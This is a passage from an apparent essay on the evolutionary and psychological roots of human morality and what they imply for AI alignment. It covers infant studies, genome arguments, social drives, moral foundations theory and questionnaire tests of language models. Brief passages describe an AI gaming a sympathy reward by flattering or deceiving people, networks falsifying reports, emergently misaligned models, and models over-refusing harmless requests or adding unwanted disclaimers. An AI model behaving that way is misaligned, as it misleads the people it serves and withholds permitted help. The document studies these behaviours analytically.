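Scarf and colleagues had a simpler explanation for the babies' choices. They noticed that the climber bounced after the helper got it to the top, and suggested that babies like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded with new versions of the show that set bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal. She attributed the babies' preference to the climber's gaze.

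Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice failed to repeat the result of a related experiment about opening a box, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran the hill study following detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies reached for the helper.

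ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once, ran a much larger test. Kelsey Lucca led the study, known as ManyBabies 4, and Hamlin was on the team. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies with a standardised version of the hill show, following a plan registered in advance. The analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Among the babies who saw the climber helped and hindered, 49.34% chose the helper. Others saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of them chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50%, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

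The loss of almost half the babies is a weakness, because the ones who remain may not be typical, though experiments like this always lose some who cry, look away or refuse to choose. Even if only half of the 567 saw the social version, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, which rules out both the 2007 rate of more than 90% and a modest preference of 60%. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a co-author called the project a success for team science and mentioned that ManyBabies 3, which repeated a different infant finding, had found no effect either.

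Researchers still find a preference for helpers when they measure where babies look instead of what they reach for. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 babies a recorded puppet show over video calls. One rabbit returned a bear's dropped ball and another ran off with it, and 22 babies then looked longer at the rabbit that had returned it. The preference was much weaker in further experiments where one rabbit behaved the same way four times and broke the pattern once. When the exception came last, 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more overall, and when it came first, 35 of 69 did, almost exactly half.

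Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies two looping videos side by side. In one, a ball struggled to get up a slope and another ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, with average looking times of 46 seconds for helping and 30 for hindering. A preregistered repeat gave the same count. When the ball on the slope was lifeless, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push, so the upward movement alone does not explain the result. But the team could not repeat this control because the lead author moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

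It is not clear that the newborns were judging anybody. They also looked longer at one ball approaching another than at one moving away, though neither movement involves help, and Geraci and colleagues leave open whether babies' earliest responses are moral or merely social. Looking is also an ambiguous measure, since people stare at things they don't approve of, such as car crashes. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that babies take a helpful act to show how the helper feels about that particular recipient, not whether the helper is good.

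ManyBabies 4 is strong evidence against one specific claim, that babies between about six and ten months old reliably reach for the helper in the hill show. Researchers can therefore no longer cite the 2007 experiment as proof of an inborn moral sense. The null result does not rule out that babies evaluate others in some other way, and it does not affect Mikhail's argument, which concerns older children. It also does not show that people learn to prefer helpers, because an adaptation can appear late, as walking does.

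If that last defence lets nativists accept both a preference at five days and the absence of one at nine months, neither finding tested their theory much. Nativists also disagree about timing. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who credits young babies with six systems of core knowledge, thinks the two social systems do not work together before ten months, and that younger babies therefore cannot understand social goals. Hamlin disputes this in *Core morality?* (2023).

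### Turner's argument from the genome

If people are born with a moral response to cheating or death, their genes must attach that response to the right thoughts. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes have no plausible way to do this for most such thoughts.

Turner's argument starts from an engineering problem. Suppose developers want an AI system to value trees. The system will probably form an internal representation of trees during training, but nobody can predict beforehand which of its internal numbers will encode it. So nobody can write a program in advance that reads off the system's estimate of how many trees there are. Turner thinks the same problem applies to genes. A child learns the concept of death through experience, and genes don't determine which neural connections will encode it, so they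 cannot wire a fear circuit to those connections. The senses are an exception, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places. Genes could build a simple detector for cute faces there and connect it to a reward.

Turner infers that genes supply fairly simple equipment (the brain's layout, its learning rules and a set of basic rewards) and that people's values form as they learn. According to Turner, genes cannot directly detect thoughts about one's own family, the belief that someone is running a scam, or the wish to punish the scammer. The scam example is very close to the cheater detector that Cosmides and Tooby proposed. If Turner is right, nearly everyone could still become especially sensitive to cheating, but that sensitivity would have to develop from simpler rewards and the common experience of dealing with cheats.

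Turner doubts that genes could find a concept by targeting the place in the brain where it usually forms, because the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. A circuit aimed at the usual location of the concept of a person would miss in their case, yet they care about other people. He guessed that there was less than a 4% chance that some more elaborate genetic workaround explains why people care about each other. After talking to another researcher, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

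The lower figure was partly due to an old dispute over whether pecking in chicks is innate. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought it was. Zing-Yang Kuo had traced it to movements that the embryo makes inside the egg, and in the 1950s Daniel Lehrman objected that calling a behaviour innate does nothing to explain how it develops.

Readers of Turner's post suggested ways evolution might have got round the problem. One is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow the first moving thing it sees, normally its mother. A crude inborn detector only has to pick out the right target briefly, early in life, before a more accurate learned concept takes over. A ewe's bond with her own lamb forms in a similar way. Her genes make it very likely that she will bond with the right lamb, even though they contain no description of it. Another reader pointed out that animals were regulating hunger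 and finding mates long before they had large learning brains. Evolution could have tied later learning to those older bodily signals, so that an animal comes to value whatever relieves its hunger.

These replies leave much of Turner's argument intact, since in both cases the animal still has to learn what it values. But they undermine the inference from "genes cannot specify the concept" to "the built-in part is simple", because a programme that makes a mother bond with a particular newborn within hours is much more complex than a liking for sugar.

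### Miller's evidence from twins and his model for AI

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that Turner's approach underestimates the genes. In *The heritability of human values*, he criticises shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. According to shard theory, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each formed by past rewards in particular kinds of situation. Miller's evidence comes from behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences account for differences between people. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. A simple estimate of heritability is therefore

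heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

If scores on a questionnaire about helping others correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, the heritability is 0.4, meaning genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in scores. Twin studies have found substantial heritability for personality and political attitudes, and some have found it for scores on moral foundations questionnaires.

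Turner replies that mathematical ability is also heritable, although natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured our ancestors for their skill at algebra. Genes might affect it indirectly, for example by changing how quickly a brain region learns. A trait can also have low heritability even though genes build it. Most people with fewer than ten fingers lost some in accidents, so genetic differences explain little of the variation in how many fingers people have. Miller's evidence shows that genes influence differences in generosity between people, but twin studies cannot settle Turner's question about what everyone starts with.

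Miller also thinks shard theory confines the influence of genes mostly to the time before birth. One person who replied to his post denies this, because an inborn reward system can change with age, as sexual desire does at puberty.

Miller has also suggested that AI researchers treat evolution as a partly solved alignment problem. Genes cannot see or think, but they build brains that mostly act in ways that spread them. People may one day be in a similar position with AI systems far more capable than themselves. His main illustration is a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which simple creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that judged whether its situation was good or bad. The simulated world gave no rewards. Creatures inherited the judging network unchanged and learned during their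 lives to do whatever it rated highly. Those that inherited a bad judging network could learn to run towards predators, and they died without offspring.

Over many generations, natural selection improved animals' internal reward systems. Miller argues that it produced many specialised ones, with separate rewards for food, mates, avoiding disease and so on. A single reward for reproductive success would rely on poor evidence, and animals would learn from it too slowly. Other animals could also exploit it, as could the animal itself. This suggests that AI designers should distrust any plan that depends on one clever reward.

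The comparison gives developers more reason for caution than for confidence, and Miller largely agrees. Selection produced working rewards only after countless animals with bad ones had died, and developers of a powerful AI system cannot use that method. The rewards it produced are also imperfect. Selection made sex rewarding because it led to children, but people who use contraception pursue sex while deliberately avoiding having children.

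### Byrnes's social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, agrees with Turner that most of the brain learns from scratch, and with Miller that the built-in rewards are numerous and specific. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that genes specify. One of its main roles is to supply the rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Some of these innate drives are social, and Byrnes thinks compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness all grow out of them.

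This raises Turner's problem again, because nothing in the hypothalamus represents a friend's disappointment. In outline, Byrnes's solution begins with crude inborn detectors for signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. The Learning Subsystem learns to predict when those detectors will respond, and eventually just thinking about a person produces the same signal. Thinking about that person's pain also sets off a faint version of one's own reaction to pain. When both signals arrive together, a simple circuit can treat the pain as someone else's and issue a suitable reward or penalty, without any information about who is hurt or why.

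Byrnes described two of the resulting drives in 2025. *Social drives 1* covers "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant when people we like feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. If we regard someone as an enemy, the effect reverses and we enjoy their suffering. *Social drives 2* covers "Approval Reward", the pleasure of having other people think well of us, which Byrnes uses to explain why people follow and enforce norms.

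Others doubt that evolution had to build in a drive for sympathy. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from learning. On his account, a brain that has learned to dread its own pain will also react to the sight of someone else's, because the two situations are similar. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things. For example, a person can like feta but not tofu. People might also learn to be kind because kindness gets good reactions. That could explain much everyday politeness, but it doesn't explain well why people care about those who will never know of their concern.

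Readers found other gaps in the theory. One cited research showing that being outdone at something we care about threatens our self-esteem more when the other person is close to us, which is odd if friends' happiness is rewarding. People can also feel real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. A single setting that runs from friend to enemy does not fit either case very well. A reader also noted that wanting approval can keep a norm going once people enforce it but cannot explain how people started enforcing it, especially for harmless offences such as dressing badly. The reply was that the first pressure to conform may have other causes, and that approval then reinforces this pressure.

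Byrnes's account is a detailed hypothesis about how genes could produce concern for others despite Turner's obstacle, but it does not yet have experimental support like that for parental care in mice.

### Writing sympathy as a reward function

A developer who wanted to give an AI system something like Sympathy Reward would have to write it down. A crude version adds up one term for each person:

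reward = sum of (attention × friendliness × well-being).

Attention, from 0 to 1, is how much the system is thinking about the person. Friendliness runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. Well-being is the system's estimate of how the person feels, and is negative if they are suffering.

Each of these quantities causes problems. If a friend's well-being is −4 and the system is paying full attention, it receives −4, and it can escape the penalty by helping the friend or by thinking about something else. People often do the latter, and the subtitle of Byrnes's post on sympathy mentions both compassion and dehumanization. If the system's friendliness to someone is −0.5, it receives a reward of 2 when that person's well-being is −4. The well-being term is only an estimate, so the system could raise it by flattering people or deceiving itself. Some of Balogh's child networks exploited a similar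 weakness by falsifying reports.

The designer could set attention and friendliness to 1 for everybody. That would remove the incentives to look away and to enjoy an enemy's pain, but it would also replace the human drive with something closer to the utilitarian principle of maximising everyone's total well-being, which a designer would need ethical arguments to adopt. Even then, nobody has specified how the system should recognise that it is thinking about a person, how strong this reward should be compared with the rewards for doing its job, or what experiences the system needs to learn the right lessons from the reward.

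In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that mammals share, including care, fear, rage and play. Sarma and Hay suggest using this part as the starting model for a value-learning system, of the kind they also considered in a later proposal with Safron. They imagine the system studying the world's books and films and gradually filling in what culture has added.

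Sarma and Hay do not distinguish between using the mammalian part as knowledge about people and using it as the system's own motivation, and the difference matters a great deal. In one of their examples, a household robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. To avoid this, the robot has to know that people become attached to their pets, but it need not be attached to the pet itself. Similarly, it should be able to recognise rage, but nobody would want it to feel any. Designers can use the list of mammalian emotions to help a system understand people without deciding that the system should have those emotions.

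### Specifying values or the conditions for learning them

If genes never contained a description of what people should care about, a designer might do better to copy the conditions under which people learn to care. But the designer would then have less control over the result. People in every society presumably start with much the same built-in rewards, yet their ideas of a fair offer in the ultimatum game differ widely. Human children also have bodies and depend on a family for years. Neither is true of a language model, so adding a human-like reward to its training would not recreate the conditions under which that reward produces human values.

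Developers also have options that evolution lacked. Turner's obstacle arises because genes have to act before the concept exists. A language model has already learned much about cheating by the end of pretraining, so developers can write "do not cheat the customer" and train the model on that principle. They can also examine the model's internal activity afterwards and adjust it, as in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. Even with these options, the model may still learn to avoid only what its graders recognise as cheating.

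A designer can specify some values and leave others to learning. The case for specifying a value is strongest where a mistake would do serious harm before anyone noticed. A company might therefore write down that its assistant must never deceive users about money and test the trained system for this, while letting it learn from examples how to break bad news tactfully.

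## Moral foundations theory and its measurements

A developer who decides to specify some values must still decide which ones to consider. Moral foundations theory provides the best-known list with an evolutionary explanation. It dates from 2004, when Jonathan Haidt and the psychologist Craig Joseph reviewed what anthropologists and evolutionary psychologists had written about morality and looked for recurring concerns. The list soon settled at five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

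The theory makes three claims, any of which could be false while the others were true. The first is that these concerns are distinct, so that pity for a hurt child and respect for a parent aren't two forms of the same thing. The second is that the concerns are innate but revised by culture. Haidt and colleagues take their definition of "innate" from Gary Marcus. An innate trait is organised before experience, like the first draft of a book, and experience then revises it. For example, Brahmins whom the anthropologist Richard Shweder studied in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke the rules about pollution by death. According to the theory, a general readiness to worry about contamination had developed there into a detailed rule about mourning. The third claim is that selection favoured each concern because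 it solved a particular problem our ancestors faced.

The table pairs each proposed problem with an item from the theory's original questionnaire, as quoted in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*.

| Foundation | Proposed ancestral problem | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" |
| Fairness | Gaining from exchange without being cheated | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" |
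| Loyalty | Keeping a coalition together | "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself" |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | "Whether or not someone conformed to the traditions of society" |
| Purity | Avoiding disease | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" |

These problems are plausible, but plausible problems are easy to propose. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* tests the idea somewhat more rigorously by treating each concern as a change to the payoffs in a simple two-player game. All five concerns can survive natural selection in this model, but a smaller set is enough to describe every preference that survives. The model therefore gives no reason to expect selection to have produced all five. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, also object that the list ignores the theory of cooperation.

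### The questionnaire and its 2023 revision

Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation. For half the items, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). For the other half, they rate how strongly they agree with a statement, also from 0 to 5. The score for a foundation is the average of its six answers.

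In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers have replicated this result many times, and it made the theory a popular explanation of political disagreement.

The questionnaire worked less well in other countries. In Iran, researchers had trouble translating an item about acts being wrong because they are unnatural, and the answers did not group together as they did in the United States. In many places, people's answers to the six items for a single foundation were poorly correlated. Critics also complained that "fairness" covered both giving everyone the same and giving people what they have earned, which often conflict.

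Atari, Haidt and colleagues responded in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They wrote 116 statements and cut them to 36 over a series of surveys, drawing on 25 populations in all. People now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The new version keeps care, loyalty, authority and purity but splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Someone who scores high on equality thinks the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and someone who scores high on proportionality thinks hard workers should end up with more.

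The split between equality and proportionality seems justified, since the correlation between them averaged only 0.21 across the 19 countries of the main survey, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. An assistant dividing a bonus among a team could satisfy one and violate the other, so an instruction to "be fair" would not specify which to follow.

### Do the foundations appear as separate groups?

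Researchers test whether the foundations are distinct with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. With the original questionnaire, a five-group model usually fitted the answers better than a model with one or two groups, but in most studies it still fell short of the usual standard for a good fit.

Studies also disagreed on how many factors underlie people's answers. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for five in 30 societies, using a shortened questionnaire, although the strength of the link between items and foundations differed between Western and other societies. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used samples totalling 11,496 people and found that none of the existing models fitted adequately. Their own model had seven foundations, separating loyalty to clan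 from loyalty to country, and purity from sanctity. In the same year, Craig Harper and Darren Rhodes suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, could account for British respondents' answers.

The MFQ-2 did better, with Atari and colleagues finding the same six groups of statements in all 19 countries, among 3,902 people. This is the best evidence for distinct concerns, but some of the separation between the groups comes from how the team chose the statements. They started the main survey with 50, dropped 14 that were linked to more than one foundation, and then checked the fit of the remaining 36 on the same people.

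Purity is the least tidy of the six. A statement's loading measures how strongly it goes with its group, and on the purity factor the loadings were:

| Statement about | Loading on purity |
|---|---|
| Chastity as a virtue | 0.84 |
| Admiring people who stay virgins until marriage | 0.79 |
| Unease at a harmless sexual fetish | 0.48 |
| Foul language | 0.29 |
| Preferring natural medicines | 0.25 |
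| Treating the body like a temple | 0.21 |

So the purity score mostly captures attitudes to sex. The statement about the body as a temple was more closely linked to authority (0.37) than to purity. People with the same underlying level of concern also responded to the purity statements differently in different countries. About 40% of the figures that should match across countries did not, compared with an accepted limit of 25%. A designer should therefore be wary of concluding much from the gap between Egypt's average purity score of 4.19 and Ireland's 2.51.

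Researchers often group the foundations into two broader domains. "Individualising" concerns (care and fairness) protect individuals, while "binding" concerns (loyalty, authority and purity) hold groups together. Americans' answers fit this division fairly well. But when Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the six foundations in 19 countries, they found a single cluster in 16 of them. Only Ireland and New Zealand showed a division similar to the American one, and Peru showed a different division.

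Factor analysis can't show where any of these groups came from. A religion that teaches several rules together could produce a group of linked answers without any inborn module. Factor analysis also works on differences between people, so it would miss a concern that everybody shared equally.

### Twin studies and the claim of innateness

Haidt and colleagues expected people's scores to be partly heritable. In 2017 Kevin Smith and colleagues published a test of this using Australian twins they had surveyed twice, about two years apart. They found little evidence of heritability, and individuals' scores changed a good deal between the surveys, which is odd if the scores reflect stable inborn dispositions.

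In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt blamed the measurements. The first survey had used only two items per foundation, and Haidt's team had already discarded three of the ten items as poor. Using older data from 28,596 people, Haidt calculated the scales' reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as random error increases. It averaged 0.74 for the full questionnaire, 0.71 for a version with four items per foundation, and 0.53 for the two-item scales.

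Random error makes identical twins look less alike, and so lowers the estimate of heritability. In the simplest model,

estimated heritability = true heritability × reliability.

If the true value were 0.4, the two-item scales would give about 0.21 (0.4 × 0.53), an effect that is easy to miss.

Smith's team had defended the short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-item versions. Haidt pointed out that the longer scales contained the shorter ones, and got a correlation of 0.74 from columns of random numbers arranged in the same way. The lowest of the team's correlations was therefore no better than chance, though the highest was. Haidt's objection to short scales also applies less to the second survey, which used four items per foundation. Its reliability was 0.71, so a true heritability of 0.4 should still have shown up as about 0.28.

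Zakharin and Bates (2022) then combined two twin studies with 2,020 participants and got a very different result. They estimated heritability at 49% for the individualising domain and 66% for the binding domain. The evidence for genetic influences on single foundations was less consistent, and at least two of the five showed no significant genetic influence of their own. Zakharin and Bates suggest that people may learn the difference between, for example, authority and loyalty, though they add that their short questionnaires may have been too weak to detect separate genetic effects. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, by Smith and Peter Hatemi, measured moral judgement with dilemmas instead of foundation items and did find that it was heritable.

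Genes probably affect how people score. But the strongest genetic evidence is for two broad domains, and scores don't separate into those domains in most of the countries that Atari and colleagues surveyed. As with Miller's twins, heritability is also a poor test of the theory, because the theory is about a first draft that everyone shares. Haidt expected some heritability because almost every aspect of personality has it. Nearly any theory would predict the same, so finding it is only weak support for moral foundations theory.

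There is also some doubt about whether people's foundation scores come before their politics or after. Hatemi, Smith and Crabtree reported in the American Journal of Political Science (2019) that people's ideology predicted their scores better than the scores predicted ideology. Some people may decide what they think about authority based on which party they support.

Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland had attacked the claim that the foundations are innate more directly in 2011. They argued that anyone who calls a foundation an innate module should have evidence from genetics or neuroscience about how it is built, and that Haidt and Joseph had almost none. They also thought the term "module" had become too loose to explain much, and asked why the list included these five concerns and not others. Haidt and Joseph replied that psychologists can identify a foundation before anyone knows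 its biology, and accepted that their list was ad hoc.

The reply is fair, since breeders knew that traits were inherited long before anybody had heard of DNA. But the claim that the foundations are innate still rests on indirect evidence such as early appearance in infants, and the helper and hinderer experiments, once a good example for care, have not held up. The idea that culture edits an innate first draft makes the claim even harder to test. If a concern is strong in one society and barely noticeable in another, the theory's defenders can say that culture revised the draft. They would need to specify how much revision the theory allows.

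### Disgust and purity

The link between purity and disease led to a prediction that was easy to test. Disgust keeps people away from rotten food and infected wounds. If moral concern about purity grew out of this reaction, and if quick emotional responses drive moral judgement, as Haidt argues, then people who feel disgusted by something unrelated to a wrongdoing should judge it more harshly.

Early experiments seemed to confirm that disgust makes moral judgements harsher. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust on reading an ordinary word, such as "often". Participants then gave harsher moral ratings to stories containing the word. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues disgusted people with a bad smell, a filthy desk, an unpleasant memory or a film clip, and reported harsher judgements, mainly among those who paid close attention to their own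 bodily sensations. Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz (2011) gave 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water and asked how wrong various acts were. On a 100-point scale, the wrongness ratings averaged about 78 after the bitter drink, 60 after the sweet one and 62 after water.

In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust raised the severity of moral judgements by 0.11 standard deviations on average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 2 points, compared with the 17 or so that the bitter drink appeared to add. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01, which is effectively zero.

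Tastes and smells had produced the largest effects in the pooled data, so the drink experiment was a good one to repeat. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated it in 11 studies with 1,137 participants, about 20 times as many as in the original. The average effect was smaller than the original, and its margin of error included zero. Schnall and colleagues had objected that the meta-analysis ignored the people most attentive to their bodies. But David Johnson and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the 2008 experiments with much larger samples and found no effect among those people either.

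These results count strongly against the claim that a passing feeling of disgust makes people harsher judges. They are weaker evidence against the widely accepted idea that people find some acts both disgusting and wrong. But the experiments were the main causal evidence connecting purity to disease avoidance. Without them, the connection rests mostly on correlations that have many possible explanations, such as the tendency of easily disgusted people to score higher on purity.

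### Harm as the basis of all moral judgement

Kurt Gray and colleagues think the whole list of moral foundations is a mistake. In their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see someone intentionally harming a victim who can suffer. Cultures and parties differ in who or what they regard as vulnerable. On this view, a conservative who condemns blasphemy sees damage to souls or to society, and is applying the same mental template as a liberal who condemns pollution.

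Haidt's best-known counterexample is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and are glad they did. Most people call it wrong. They offer reasons involving harm, and when an interviewer reminds them that those harms don't occur in the story, many stick to their judgement without being able to defend it. Haidt concluded that something other than harm caused the judgement. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people don't believe the story and think the siblings probably will suffer.

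Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested in 2014 whether people invent such harms afterwards to justify themselves. They asked participants whether supposedly harmless wrongs had victims, and made some of them answer quickly. The hurried participants saw more victims, though they should have seen fewer if people see victims only after searching for a justification. Gray and Jared Keeney added in 2015 that experiments on purity tend to use strange, rather mild offences, while experiments on harm use familiar and serious ones. A difference that researchers attribute to purity may therefore be due to the strangeness of the offences.

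Haidt's collaborators have answered both points. Graham argued that differences between the foundations remain when researchers account for weirdness and severity. He and Ravi Iyer had earlier complained that Gray's notion of harm was so vague that they needed to ask 44 clarifying questions about it. If damage to a soul or to the social order counts as harm, then almost any moral objection can be described in terms of harm, and the theory risks being true by definition. Even when people quickly report a victim, perceiving the victim may not have caused their judgement, since both could follow from an immediate sense that the act is wrong.

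Gray's side has the stronger argument about purity. When Gray and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023, they counted about nine meanings of the word, from respecting God to not eating revolting food. That range is consistent with the low loadings on the MFQ-2's purity statements. It is harder to see how harm could replace proportionality. People who think a lazy colleague shouldn't get the same bonus as a hard-working one may be able to name a victim, but their complaint is about what each person deserves.

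A developer who trained a system to avoid harm in the ordinary sense would miss much of what both sides describe. The system has to learn that many people object to burning a flag, whether the act violates loyalty or harms a nation.

### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

Researchers typically give a language model the questionnaire one item at a time, with the instructions and the numbered answers. A short program extracts the number from each reply. The answers can vary from run to run, so researchers repeat the process and average the scores, as with a person. Early studies did this with models such as GPT-3. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave four models the 36 items of the MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times per language. Kirgis's comparison of models with people uses the same kind of answers.

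Such scores are useful only if they are stable and predict what the model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined both properties in 17 models, including versions of Gemini, Llama and Qwen. They used the original moral foundations questionnaire and established tests of sexism and racism.

When Jung and colleagues rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans who answered both versions. Most models also kept at least three quarters of their answers when the researchers changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". But when the answer options were listed in reverse order, most models became much less consistent on all three tests. In the worst case they mention, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism test. People with an opinion usually choose the same answer wherever it is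 printed, so a model that switches may be responding more to an option's position than to its meaning.

A model's ranking of the moral foundations may be more stable than its scores. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a Norwegian translation of the questionnaire with four different endings to the prompt, such as "Answer:" and "Number:". The average scores shifted, but three of the endings produced the same ranking of the five foundations, and the fourth swapped one pair. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.96, where 1 means they are identical. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which concerns a model rates highest, but the result comes from a single model far smaller than those most people use.

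Larger changes to the prompt do alter the profile. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models scored fairly high on care in most languages, but their scores on the other foundations varied substantially with the language of the question. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), asking models to play one character raised their authority and purity scores, while asking them to play another lowered their scores on most of the foundations. People's answers can also depend on the language they are using, but people don't usually change their attitude to authority when told to play someone else. A company that publishes its model's "moral profile" would have to state which language and role the profile applies to.

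To see whether the scores predicted behaviour, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. GPT-4o then graded how far the advice favoured each foundation, so advising someone not to stand up to an authority figure counted towards authority. Across the three tests, the models' scores had weak positive or negative correlations with their behaviour. On sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get the best scores.

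The moral comparison included only 16 models, because one other could not follow the instructions well enough. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest link between scores and advice could have gone unnoticed. But using the questionnaire in place of observing what a model does would require a strong link, and there was no sign of one.

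Even a reliable questionnaire written for language models can reveal very little about how they behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the problem was the use of human questionnaires by writing 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered all the items 30 times, and the answers formed five reliable factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, and the highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity.

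Two other studies support the same conclusion using personality and values tests instead of moral ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' self-reports could not predict their behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies the obvious purpose of many test items as a likely reason. A model that has learned to give acceptable answers can recognise a question about sexism and answer it well, but a request for a reference letter contains no similar cue to avoid sexism.

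The scores do carry some information, however. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gave the MFQ-2 to three sizes of a model before and after further training on trivia that left them misaligned. On the study's own scale, the average care score moved from −0.43 to 0.15 and the authority score from −0.25 to 0.17, while equality and purity hardly changed. A developer could therefore use the questionnaire as a quick check, treating a sudden change between two versions of a model as a reason to examine its behaviour, even if the scores don't describe that behaviour.

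Looking inside a model avoids the problem of self-report but still relies on categories chosen in advance. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* identified patterns of activity using short stories that people had already sorted by foundation, then checked the patterns against labelled Reddit posts. This is good evidence that models can tell the categories apart, but not that the categories are natural ones, because a model that has read enough horoscopes could well have a distinct pattern for each sign of the zodiac.

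### Using the list without the evolutionary claims

A hospital that builds an assistant for bereaved families could use the list of foundations when writing test conversations. If its staff think only about suffering and fairness, they may never test how the assistant talks to a family that refuses an autopsy because they believe the body must stay whole, or to a son who feels bound to follow his father's wishes against his own judgement. The assistant will have to respond to families' concerns about purity whether purity is an evolved module, a set of religious teachings or a belief about harm to the dead. The staff should also add concerns that the list leaves out, since the MFQ-2 has no statements about honesty or privacy.

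The evidence is far too weak to justify building the foundations into an AI system as the basic parts of human morality, with a weight for each. Nobody has shown that people are born with five or six separate moral modules, and the name of a foundation can be misleading about what its score measures. For instance, most of the MFQ-2's equality statements are about money or resources. A designer who used that score to set a system's concern for equality would be setting its views on income distribution, and might believe that the setting also covered equal treatment before the law.

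## The claim that moral rules everywhere serve cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry derives his list of moral concerns from game theory, whereas Haidt and Joseph drew theirs from earlier research. His theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. Because there are several such problems, there should be several kinds of morality, and game theory should predict what they are.

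### Seven problems and seven kinds of morality

In this theory, cooperation covers any interaction from which both sides can come out ahead. Curry and colleagues list seven types.

| Problem | Solution | What people should call good |
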